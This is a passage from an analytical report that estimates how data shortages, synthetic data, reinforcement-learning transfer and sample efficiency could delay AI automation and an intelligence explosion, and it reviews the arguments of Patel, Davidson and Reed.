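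Meta's failure doesn't prove that recording can't work elsewhere. Meta made recording compulsory and then failed to protect the data. A company that paid volunteers and stored their recordings safely might do better, but it would record fewer people, and they might not be the ones whose work is most worth recording.

Davidson doubts that privacy law will be a strong barrier. Companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers under standard contracts, a model can be trained inside a firm's own systems, and AI should become better at removing protected details. He also expects competition to wear down the remaining resistance, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to avoid doing the same. He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion, but accepts that the law could add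 real delay in heavily regulated ones.

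## Allowing for synthetic data and reinforcement learning

If an AI system can produce a record itself, an engineer doesn't have to spend six months making it. The 2025 critique dismissed such substitutes, arguing that a model can't write good examples of work it can't yet do. The worry is reasonable, since a model can only draw on what it has learned. Whether a model can learn more from synthetic data depends on what else goes into making the data.

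### Four ways of making data

The simplest method is rewriting, in which a model turns a web page into, for example, an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. The facts all come from the original page, but the next model trains on them in several wordings. Rewriting can produce more training data from existing text, but it can't supply records of work that nobody wrote down.

A second method is to have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a check. The new information comes from the check. If one attempt in eight passes, learning which one provides three bits (log<sub>2</sub> 8), as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small open model, describes a variant in which a larger model turned school mathematics problems into short programs, changed the numbers, and ran the programs to get the right answers.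 These problems made up 28.5 million of the 58 billion tokens in a training stage that raised the small model's score on a school mathematics test from 10.8 to 59.8. Only part of this gain can be credited to the problems, because the stage also included other mathematics and the team made the problems from the test's own practice questions.

Developers can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The information then comes from the stronger model's training data. Distillation helps developers who are behind, but the leading developer has no stronger model to distill. Small models trained this way often fail on rare knowledge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

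In a reinforcement learning environment, the model gets information from the results of its actions, such as an error message, a failed test or a final score. Some of this information may be new to everyone, as when an experiment gives an unexpected result. People still have to design most environments, and AI companies buy many of them.

### Training on a model's own output

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models get worse over several generations because each one trains on the output of the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that using such output indiscriminately causes irreversible defects. They used a small language model called OPT-125m, according to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. Popular Science's *AI trained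 on AI churns out gibberish garbage* says they trained the first generation on human text and then made nine more. Given a paragraph about church architecture, the last generation just repeated the words "black@tailed jackrabbits".

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and that each generation of models trains on 10,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first synthetic collection never mentions the disease, in which case no later collection can mention it either. After nine rounds, the chance that the disease has vanished is 83%. Real models also add errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on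 synthetic data.

But developers have no reason to discard their human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays bounded if each generation keeps the real data and adds synthetic data to it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites the same result.

To see why this works, suppose we estimate the average height in a country from 1,000 people, generate 1,000 synthetic heights around that estimate, estimate the average again, and repeat until we have ten batches, including the original. If we use only the newest batch each time, every batch adds the same expected squared error, so the total after ten batches is ten times what it was after the first. If we pool all the batches instead, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the pool, so it adds only a hundredth as much squared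 error as the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55 times the squared error from the first batch, and it would stay below 1.65 times however many batches we added.

However, 1.55 is still worse than the value of 1 before we added any synthetic heights, and much worse than the 0.1 we would get from 10,000 real people. Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but it doesn't make unchecked synthetic data a substitute for more real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that sounds far more pessimistic, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt further improvement. Both results can be true, because the error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

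Experiments with actual language models have gone better than the theory suggests. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of large-scale pre-training. Mixing rewritten text with natural text caused no visible degradation, while synthetic textbooks produced some of the patterns of collapse. A plausible reason is that rewritten text keeps the facts of the original, whereas a synthetic textbook relies more on the model's memory.

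*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) varied the synthetic share of the training data from 0% to 50% in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest share that did no harm differed between tasks and grew with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. The leading models have far more than 12 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues at that size.

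### The claim that 1% does harm

The 2025 critique also says that adding even 1% of synthetic data measurably harms long-context fine-tuning, which is post-training for work with long inputs. The claim almost certainly comes from *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on short conversations, then tried replacing some of these with long synthetic examples. The average score on long-context tasks was 55.7 with no synthetic examples, 54.1 with 1% and 43.3 with 50%.

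The drop at 1% was small and came from one model. The drop also seems to depend on which model writes the examples. When a stronger model wrote them, the score at a 3% share was 55.4, almost the same as with none.

The larger problem is that the "0% synthetic" data was synthetic too. The short conversations came from UltraChat, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) present in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. Two copies of ChatGPT wrote all 1.5 million dialogues, one of them playing the user. The experiment compared short machine-written examples with long ones, so it can't show that synthetic data is worse than human data.

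Other researchers have had mixed results with the same choice. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) also found that short examples were enough. In *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024), a model fine-tuned only on short examples did worse at longer lengths than one with no fine-tuning. The *Instella* team reports that long synthetic examples notably improved its model, which it says contradicts the earlier finding.

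*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared real and synthetic examples of the same tasks. Real data was better every time, by 2% to 4% on two tasks and by 33% on a third. More realistic synthetic data sometimes did worse than less realistic synthetic data. Someone estimating the delay therefore can't assume that one discount applies to all synthetic data.

Most of these tests ask a model to find or combine facts in long documents. Some researchers create the documents by padding a short question with irrelevant text. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) criticises this practice for adding length without making the task harder. Such tasks are not much like a project in which a decision causes trouble eight weeks later.

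### Why a reliable check matters

*LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026) avoids part of the critique's objection. A model that reads long documents badly can't write reliable questions about them, so the model writes the questions before the documents. It first writes a short list of made-up facts, a question that requires combining several of them, and the answer. It then expands the facts into eight long documents. A program discards the question if the answer no longer appears in the text.

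The model next tries each remaining question several times, and the researchers keep only the questions it gets right on some tries and wrong on others. For their two models, this left 18% and 13% of the questions. Most of the others were too easy, and many of the questions the model always got wrong contained contradictions.

Training on these questions and on some retrieval tasks the models wrote themselves raised the smaller model's average on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4 and the larger model's from 44.6 to 45.7. Both did slightly better than with questions synthesised by a teacher model. Each figure is the average of only two runs, so the larger model's one-point gain could be due to chance. The documents were also under 1% as long as the material for a six-month project.

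The training took little compute. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained for 72 steps with 512 answers each, or about 37,000 in total. At roughly 25,000 tokens per answer, including the documents, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Filtering the questions adds 1 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The total is about a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This estimate excludes the extra compute for attention over long inputs.

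This method depends on knowing the right answer in advance. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks are often almost as good. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, or run tests on a program to see whether it passes. Genewein and colleagues mention a case where AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. The project was long but easy to check, because the new program should behave just like the old one.

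A research plan or a business strategy has no such test. A developer can ask people or another model to judge it, but they will sometimes approve bad work. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are good and *f* the share of bad attempts that pass anyway. If all the good attempts pass, the share of good work among those the developer keeps is

*p* / (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The table compares a reliable check with an unreliable one, using illustrative error rates.

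| Good attempts | Good work kept, if 1% of bad attempts pass | Good work kept, if 30% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 77% |
| 10% | 92% | 27% |
| 1% | 50% | 3% |

An unreliable check does little harm on tasks the model can already do half the time. On the hardest tasks, where the developer most needs new examples, nearly all the examples that pass will be bad. Even with a good check, many of the examples that pass will be bad when only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

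The problem is worse for long projects. *LongTraceRL* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer gives the model no feedback on its intermediate reasoning. A six-month project would produce only one such reward for more than 3 million tokens of material. Developers can add intermediate checks, but someone has to decide what counts as good progress in the second month.

### Does practice add abilities?

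Reinforcement learning could replace far more human data if it taught models new skills than if it only brought out skills they already had. The 2025 critique argues that it only brings out existing skills. It cites research in which reinforcement learning with automatic checks produced no new abilities and made the model's answers less varied, so the model did worse when given many attempts at each problem.

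The usual training method makes this plausible. In the version Wan and Chen use, the model answers each question eight times, and training favours answers that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail, no answer is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will get at least one success in only 0.8% of groups.

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* supports part of each view. In its mathematical model, pre-training on varied data creates hidden abilities that post-training can activate. But reinforcement learning also keeps improving the model as the data grows, if the tasks aren't too hard.

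Tasks that are too hard for a model to learn from early in training can become learnable later. Suppose a project has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about one project in a thousand, too few to learn from. If practice on single steps raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of projects and can start learning from whole ones. The model can then finish projects that were practically impossible for it before, even though it only practiced steps it could already do half the time.

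Recent results don't settle the dispute. Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean. New proofs can't be mere copies of training examples, but they may combine known steps, and their existence doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Wan and Chen's gains of one to three points, made without outside documents, look more like better use of existing skills.

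The length of the delay depends partly on whether developers can arrange tasks so that the model is only just able to do each one. If they can, they need human records mainly for the steps that the model never gets right by itself. This is easier to imagine for coding than for choosing a research direction, where it is hard to tell whether a step was right.

### The substitution factor

A delay model can represent all of these methods with a substitution factor *F*, the number of human records a developer needs without substitutes divided by the number it needs with them. If 1,000 human records train a model as well as 100 human records plus synthetic data, *F* is 10.

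The factor *F* should measure results, not the amount of synthetic data. For example, Ding and colleagues describe how the makers of the Alpaca model turned 175 seed tasks into 52,000 training examples, or about 300 per task. That doesn't mean *F* was 300, because nobody showed that the same result would have required 52,000 human examples, and the new information came from a stronger model.

Checkable and uncheckable work need separate factors. If *R* is the number of records needed, *c* the checkable share, and *F*<sub>c</sub> and *F*<sub>u</sub> the two factors, then

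human records = *R* × (*c* / *F*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *c*) / *F*<sub>u</sub>).

No published experiment measures either factor for long projects. Ranges of 3 to 300 for checkable work and 1 to 5 for the rest seem reasonable. Their geometric midpoints are 30 and about 2. The second range starts at 1 because a developer can always leave out synthetic data that doesn't help. The table assumes 70% of the work is checkable and starts from 100,000 records, the top of the range for the superhuman coder. As before, 20,000 people deliver 10,000 usable records every six months.

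| *F*<sub>c</sub> | *F*<sub>u</sub> | Human records | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 5 years |
| 30 | 2 | 17,333 | 1 year |
| Unlimited | 2 | 15,000 | 1 year |
| 30 | 5 | 8,333 | 6 months |

Even perfect substitutes for the checkable work hardly improve on a factor of 30, because most of the remaining records are for work that no program can check. It is therefore more useful to concentrate on estimating the checkable share and *F*<sub>u</sub>. Combining a low *R* with a high *F*<sub>c</sub> could also count the same benefit twice, because the low estimates of *R* are based partly on how quickly time horizons have grown, and today's reinforcement learning has presumably contributed to that growth.

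Substitutes also use compute, which may limit how large *F*<sub>c</sub> can be. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, one attempt at a project with 3.3 million tokens of material costs about $50. If 1% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $5,000. A human record costs $156,000 at Project Mercury's hourly rate, so the synthetic one looks much cheaper.

But the model also has to run the project's experiments. The engineer in the earlier estimate ran 900 small ones in six months. Even at $1 each, running that many raises the cost of an attempt to $950 and the cost of a success to $95,000. If it takes two synthetic successes to replace one human record, paying the engineer is cheaper. A high *F*<sub>c</sub> is therefore believable only where experiments cost very little, where the model already succeeds fairly often, or where it can learn most of what it needs from much shorter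 projects.

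## Allowing for transfer and better learning algorithms

If a model could learn to run six-month projects by practising on one-day projects in the same field, developers would need far fewer records of long projects. Any estimate of the delay has to separate this transfer across task lengths from transfer across domains, where practice in one field, such as programming, improves a model's work in another, such as law. The superhuman coder depends mainly on transfer across lengths, because short coding tasks are plentiful. Most office work would need both kinds.

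### From one field to another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by that training and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

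The average fell because three models each lost more than 20 points. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average outside their fields, although nine of them got worse. Typical transfer was therefore close to zero.

Mathematics and coding were the exception. Models that practised only coding gained 9.49 points in coding and 15.44 in mathematics. But models that practised mathematics, coding or both lost 0.27 points in the knowledge-heavy fields. Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field, and no copy improved significantly on the other fields taken together.

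Some of the losses probably have little to do with skill. One model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on a medical test where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. The model was presumably failing to answer in the expected form. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) describes the same problem in a model trained on code, whose rigid output made its answers to other questions hard to extract. It also reports that mathematics training often made coding worse. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the training method.

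Transfer can also be surprisingly large. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that practised games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it did poorly at the games. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a likely explanation, which is that practice in one field brings out knowledge the model already has in others. Mathematics, coding and science, which pre-training data covers well, gained the most from practice in other fields. Logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which are rarer in pre-training data, improved mainly when the model practised them directly. Transfer therefore seems to be weakest where data is scarce, which makes it less likely to fill gaps in the data.

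Transfer also works better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared practice on problems with checkable answers to practice on open-ended requests, where a reward model (a model trained to score replies) graded the responses. Open-ended practice improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as mathematics practice did. With automatic checks, gains on open-ended work soon levelled off, whatever the model practised on. More checkable coding tasks are therefore unlikely to teach a model good research judgement.

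Results for AI agents, which take many actions in a row, are similar. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters gained 3.32 and 3.44 points on average in the unfamiliar environments, much less than in the one they had trained in. Developers may be able to improve transfer by choosing training environments carefully. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), skills transfer better from environments that give the agent more information and require more planning.

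The most encouraging example of transfer comes from *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long office tasks, none of them in software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model also reread less material and wrote shorter changes, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. Ritchie and colleagues think the long tasks taught it to keep track of goals and check its work, but they call this a hypothesis and did not isolate the effect of task length.

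Two things weaken the result. The team works for Surge AI, which sells training data. The office tasks may have been closer to programming than they sound, because *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists terminals and file systems among the tools in the same collection.

### From short tasks to long ones

Task length is easy to confuse with other sources of difficulty. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from how much text a model can read at once and how much it remembers between sessions. A model could read a million tokens and still be unable to carry out a hundred-step plan.

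The clearest evidence that models can learn longer tasks from short ones is *h1* (2025). It joined existing short problems into chains, rewarded the model only for the final result, and lengthened the chains as the model improved. This method needed no new human examples. The model then got better at chains longer than any in its training, and at much harder problems. It also solved problems that the original model failed even with very many attempts, which counts against the view, described in the previous section, that reinforcement learning only brings out existing skills.

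*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) helps explain how this can happen. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But small differences multiply over a long task, and the trained model's successful runs were about e<sup>228</sup>, or 10<sup>99</sup>, times as likely under the trained model as under the original. A model can therefore be able to do every step of a project and still have almost no chance of putting the steps together. If so, developers can teach most of the steps with short tasks and need long tasks mainly to teach the model to combine them.

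Training on single exchanges can help a model with longer tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment by the same research group in which training a model to follow instructions in a single reply raised its score for remembering instructions over a conversation by 22.1 points.

Longer examples can also do harm. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that a model trained on examples of up to 16,000 tokens was the most persistent at recovering from mistakes. But on easy tasks, it often kept changing a working program until the program broke. It solved one such task in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for a model trained on examples half as long. Eight attempts are too few to show that the difference is real, but the failed runs show how the extra persistence caused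 trouble.

All these tasks are far shorter than a six-month project. In *SERO* (2026), which tests agents on simulated household chores, a "long" task has seven or more steps. The baseline agent completed 83.5% of these in unfamiliar settings, and 89.0% of tasks with five steps or fewer. No published experiment has measured transfer from day-long work to year-long work. The closest evidence is the growth in METR's time horizons, which is consistent with transfer across task lengths but could also come from AI companies training on long records they haven't disclosed.

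### Patel's case that data drove recent progress

If transfer is limited, a developer can instead look for an algorithm with better sample efficiency, meaning one that needs less data to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. He argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data and used more compute to make that data.

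Patel counts reinforcement learning as part of this, because it uses compute to find good examples. It requires a model that already has some chance of success, so he thinks developers also need expert examples in every field. He points to job advertisements from data companies, such as those for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

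Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data matters more than training tricks. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but it can't copy training tricks that way. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because competitors also read published papers, hire each other's staff and buy more chips.

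Some evidence points the other way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. But most of the rest seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute, so algorithms did matter for the largest models. However, the paper measures savings in compute, and a method can save compute without reducing the data a model needs.

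Davidson agrees with much of Patel's point about the past. Writing for Forethought, he says that a large part of the measured efficiency gains may come from better data, and that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. The two disagree mainly about what automated research could change.

### Checking the human comparison

Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as many.

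His figure for humans is roughly right, though slightly low. A person awake 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18. At 2,000 words an hour, that is 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are 54,000 times as many, and Qwen3's 36 trillion are 129,000 times as many. Disclosed figures therefore better support a gap of about 100,000-fold than one of a million-fold.

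The most obvious objection is that people learn from everything they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that including the senses raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens per second of video gives a similar figure of 11 billion tokens for the 378 million seconds in the 105,000 waking hours. Llama 3 would then have trained on only about 1,300 times as much data as a person, and Qwen3 on about 3,200 times as much. By LeCun's count of raw visual data, even a small child has taken in more than a language model.

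Patel replies that the extra sensory data can't explain human intelligence, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. But blind people still hear and touch, and deaf people still see. His examples show that no single one of these senses is essential, but all of them together could still contribute. He also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people. That is doubtful for a child in a signing family, since sign languages are full languages.

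He has a better answer to the objection that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. The human genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the parameters of a trained model that takes up terabytes. The argument is stronger than he makes it, because each of the genome's 3 billion letters carries only two bits, so the whole genome holds just 0.75 gigabytes. Evolution may have given people a good way of learning, but the genome can't store much of what they learn.

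His strongest comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult rather than a child. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but a model that has completed pre-training still seems to need a great many examples of a new skill. This comparison is the relevant one for a delay model because the milestone depends on how many more records a trained model needs.

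Larger models are more sample-efficient, but Patel calculates that size alone can't close the gap. In the Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model's parameter term is β/α times its data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss rose above its old level. The amount of data could therefore shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>.

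This is 8.5 with the values Hoffmann and colleagues published and 7.1 with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, close to Patel's figure of about ten. The methods Kim and colleagues tested save a similar amount of data, about fivefold on general text (by extrapolation) and 17.5-fold on one mathematical collection. No known method comes near a thousandfold saving.

Even so, Patel doesn't think poor sample efficiency will prevent the automation of common tasks. A company can justify using enormous amounts of data to teach a model accountancy because it can then use the same model in billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency matters for work that often brings unfamiliar problems, and Patel counts software engineering as an example. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

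### Davidson's case for a better learning algorithm

In an article published in September 2026, Davidson accepts that trained models transfer poorly. His argument depends on distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess by playing against itself, can also learn Go. Engineers developed the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling agents. Evolution shaped human learning for life as hunters, but people now also use it to learn string theory.

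AI systems that had automated AI research could therefore look for an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. They wouldn't need data from every job in the economy to find it. Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. For example, a method developed on coding and mathematics could be tested on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government IT systems. If it learned all of these quickly, it would probably learn real jobs quickly too.

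Davidson sees several ways this could happen. Researchers might find a better training algorithm or a completely new approach to AI. They might also improve in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from material in front of it without any change to its parameters. This already takes far fewer examples than training does, though he expects models would have to store what they learn as internal "thoughts", not just words. Synthetic data is another route, because he counts only the real-world data a model needs.

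Davidson's examples of the Transformer and AlphaZero show that an algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can learn from few examples in a new one, which his plan requires. The Transformer transferred from text to images, but it still needed a great deal of data in each field. AlphaZero learned each game from a huge amount of play against itself, which is possible only when the rules are known exactly. Of his examples, only humans can learn a new field from few examples, and nobody knows how to reproduce that ability.

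AI systems will also have to match human researchers while their sample efficiency is still weak, before they can search for the new algorithm at full speed. Davidson thinks they can, because they will be faster, more numerous and better read than people. They could compensate for gaps in their judgement by testing constantly and reasoning for very long periods. But he also says that data shortages might significantly delay this phase if reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly. His optimism is about what happens after research is automated, so it is much less reassuring about the superhuman coder, which comes earlier.

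### Two slowdowns that Davidson accepts

Davidson expects two data problems during a software intelligence explosion, one of which he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials, answers and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. When AI systems invent a technique of similar importance, no such collection will exist, and a few papers won't be enough to teach it well to a model that needs many varied examples. The systems would have to generate many examples of the technique in use. Until they did, they might be worse at research with their own inventions than with the older methods.

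The other problem begins when AI systems surpass the best human experts. Developers can now improve their data by removing bad examples, hiring better experts or building tasks around existing software, all of which draw on skill that people already have. Above that level, AI systems have to construct examples better than any they have seen, which takes more reasoning and compute. Davidson thinks they can, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Experts already build tasks that they couldn't solve themselves. He adds that data in many fields has been approaching the human limit for some time, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

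He doesn't expect the quantity of data to fall short during the explosion, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. But he worries that some algorithms improve only when compute and data grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Compute would grow slowly during an explosion, so these gains might disappear, and he accepts that this could prevent an explosion altogether. He classifies this as a shortage of compute, however, so anyone who includes it in the delay from data would be measuring something different.

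### Does a constant handicap leave acceleration intact?

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data handicap, the first step might take six months and the second a month and a half, which is still four times as fast.

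The arithmetic is correct if the handicap multiplies the length of each step, but not if it adds a fixed wait. The table continues Davidson's example for two more steps and compares both cases, in months.

| Step | No handicap | Each step takes 50% longer | Each step takes half a month longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

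With a fixed wait, the steps still get shorter, but none can take less than half a month. By the fourth step, the wait accounts for nearly 90% of the time. Progress can therefore keep accelerating despite the handicap only if the handicap consists of work that gets faster as AI improves.

Writing tutorials about a new technique is probably work of that kind, but waiting for people to try a product isn't. Compute is a less clear case. If each new technique needs about as much compute for its training examples as the last one, and the number of chips hardly grows, producing the examples takes about as long each time. The wait shrinks only if better software also reduces the compute needed to produce them.

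The handicap might also grow. Each new technique builds on others that people never wrote about, so AI systems may find less and less useful human text. In Davidson's example, the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to cancel the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But if each step were naturally only 20% shorter than the last, the handicap would only have to grow by 25% per step.

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but anyone who accepts his view can use a doubling as an upper estimate. In his example, the explosion would take ten months instead of five. A later section covers the formal models of research feedback used to assess whether an explosion would accelerate even without a data shortage.

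### Reed's case that practice needs the real world

Tom Reed published his argument in May 2026, four months before Davidson's article, but it addresses the same plan. Reed claims that people and AI systems get good at most things only by practising them, and that most of the data for such practice doesn't exist. Better sample efficiency doesn't help when the data is missing, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still needs some.

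He compares today's training to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. He notes that Anthropic's Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion without playing it especially well. To show how much AI's coding ability depends on recorded work, he asks how far AI would have got at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that the same progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and he thinks most other occupations are now where programming would have been without the internet.

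Simulation doesn't solve the problem, in his view, because AI systems can't simulate what they don't yet understand. They also can't tell whether they are improving without a reliable test. Even in software, he says, maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulations also can't provide information that only real customers can reveal.

Reed applies the same reasoning to Davidson's main hope, an algorithm that can learn any job. To find one, a developer needs to compare candidate algorithms on a varied set of real problems. A closed data centre lacks the variety of real problems that evolution had. Reed also told Transformer that an automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new approaches to AI.

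Reed's argument is strong against the idea that an AI could know every job before it is deployed, but weaker against the idea that it could learn jobs quickly afterwards. A new employee also starts with no data about the firm, and becomes useful within weeks or months. Davidson accepts that AI systems will need data from real work, and his plan requires only that they learn from it at a similar speed. Reed has a point that the developer can't be sure of finding an algorithm that learns this quickly without real jobs to test it on, but Davidson would also allow some real tests.

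### What would settle the disagreement

Davidson and Reed agree that today's models need practice in each field and that AI will need real-world data for most jobs. They disagree about whether digital tasks are varied enough to identify a learning algorithm that also works on other tasks. They also disagree about how much of the missing information people could record from existing work and how much will appear only when AI systems do the work themselves.

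A direct test would be to develop a learning method entirely on coding and mathematics, stop changing it, and then count how many examples it needs to learn unfamiliar jobs. If it needed about as many as a new employee, Davidson's prediction would look much more plausible. It would support Reed if the method learned quickly only on tasks similar to those used to develop it, or if it did well on digital versions of a job but failed with real customers.

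Testing Patel's claim about past progress requires a different experiment. A developer could train models with an old and a new algorithm, each on an old and a new dataset, using the same amount of compute. Patel would be right if the new dataset produced most of the improvement with either algorithm, and wrong if the new algorithm reached the old level of skill with much less of the same data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in this way. Nobody seems to have published such a test on leading models.

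Until then, one practical sign of progress is a fall in what a developer pays to teach a model each new skill. Total spending on data is a poor guide, since it may rise only because companies want to teach more skills. If teaching a new occupation took fewer expert hours each year, sample efficiency or transfer would probably be improving. The growth of companies that build training tasks one at a time suggests that neither has improved enough to make their work unnecessary.

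### Two inputs for the delay model

To account for these arguments, the estimate of how many human records a developer needs includes two more quantities. The first is the transfer fraction τ, the share of the records that earlier training on other work makes unnecessary. If a model would need 1,000 records of six-month projects but needs only 300 after practice on week-long ones, τ is 0.7. The second is the sample-efficiency multiplier *M*(*t*), which is 1 for today's algorithms and 10 for an algorithm that needs a tenth of the data. It depends on time *t* because algorithms may improve while people are still collecting records.

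With the substitution factors from the previous section, the number becomes

human records = *R* × (1 − τ) / *M*(*t*) × (*c* / *F*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *c*) / *F*<sub>u</sub>).

The experiments measure changes in test scores, not records saved, so their results can't be converted directly into a value for τ. A range of 0 to 0.9 is reasonable for transfer from short to long coding projects. A range of 0 to 0.3 better fits the weak results for transfer from coding to office work. τ could be negative where training does harm, but a developer could then start from an earlier version of the model. Methods that researchers have tested at small scale justify a range of 1 to 10 for *M* over the next few years. A new algorithm from automated research might raise *M* to 1,000 or more, though that figure is based on human learning, not on any existing system.

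Both inputs, τ and *M*, can count a benefit twice. The low estimates of *R* assume that a model already knows the steps of a project and has to learn only how to combine them, which is a form of transfer. An estimate that uses τ should therefore start from the number of records a model would need without that prior knowledge. Davidson counts synthetic data as sample efficiency, but *M* has to exclude it because *F*<sub>c</sub> and *F*<sub>u</sub> already cover it.

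Changes in *M* over time can matter more than its value today. Suppose that a developer still needs 17,333 human records after using substitutes, as in the earlier example, and that a τ of 0.5 reduces this to 8,667. A thousand people who together deliver 500 usable records every six months would need nine years to produce them. If *M* doubled every year, they would finish in two and a half years, because by then they would have delivered 2,500 records and the developer would need only about 1,500.

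To account for Reed's objection, the estimate needs a minimum that no value of *M* can reduce. If a kind of project involves information that exists nowhere else, the developer needs at least a few records of it, and producing the first takes as long as the project. The timing of any jump in *M* matters too. An algorithm discovered by automated researchers could shorten the delay for office work, but it can't make the superhuman coder arrive sooner if those researchers depend on that coder. For that milestone, *M* should include only improvements that people can make with the help of weaker AI systems.

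## Simulating the length of the delay

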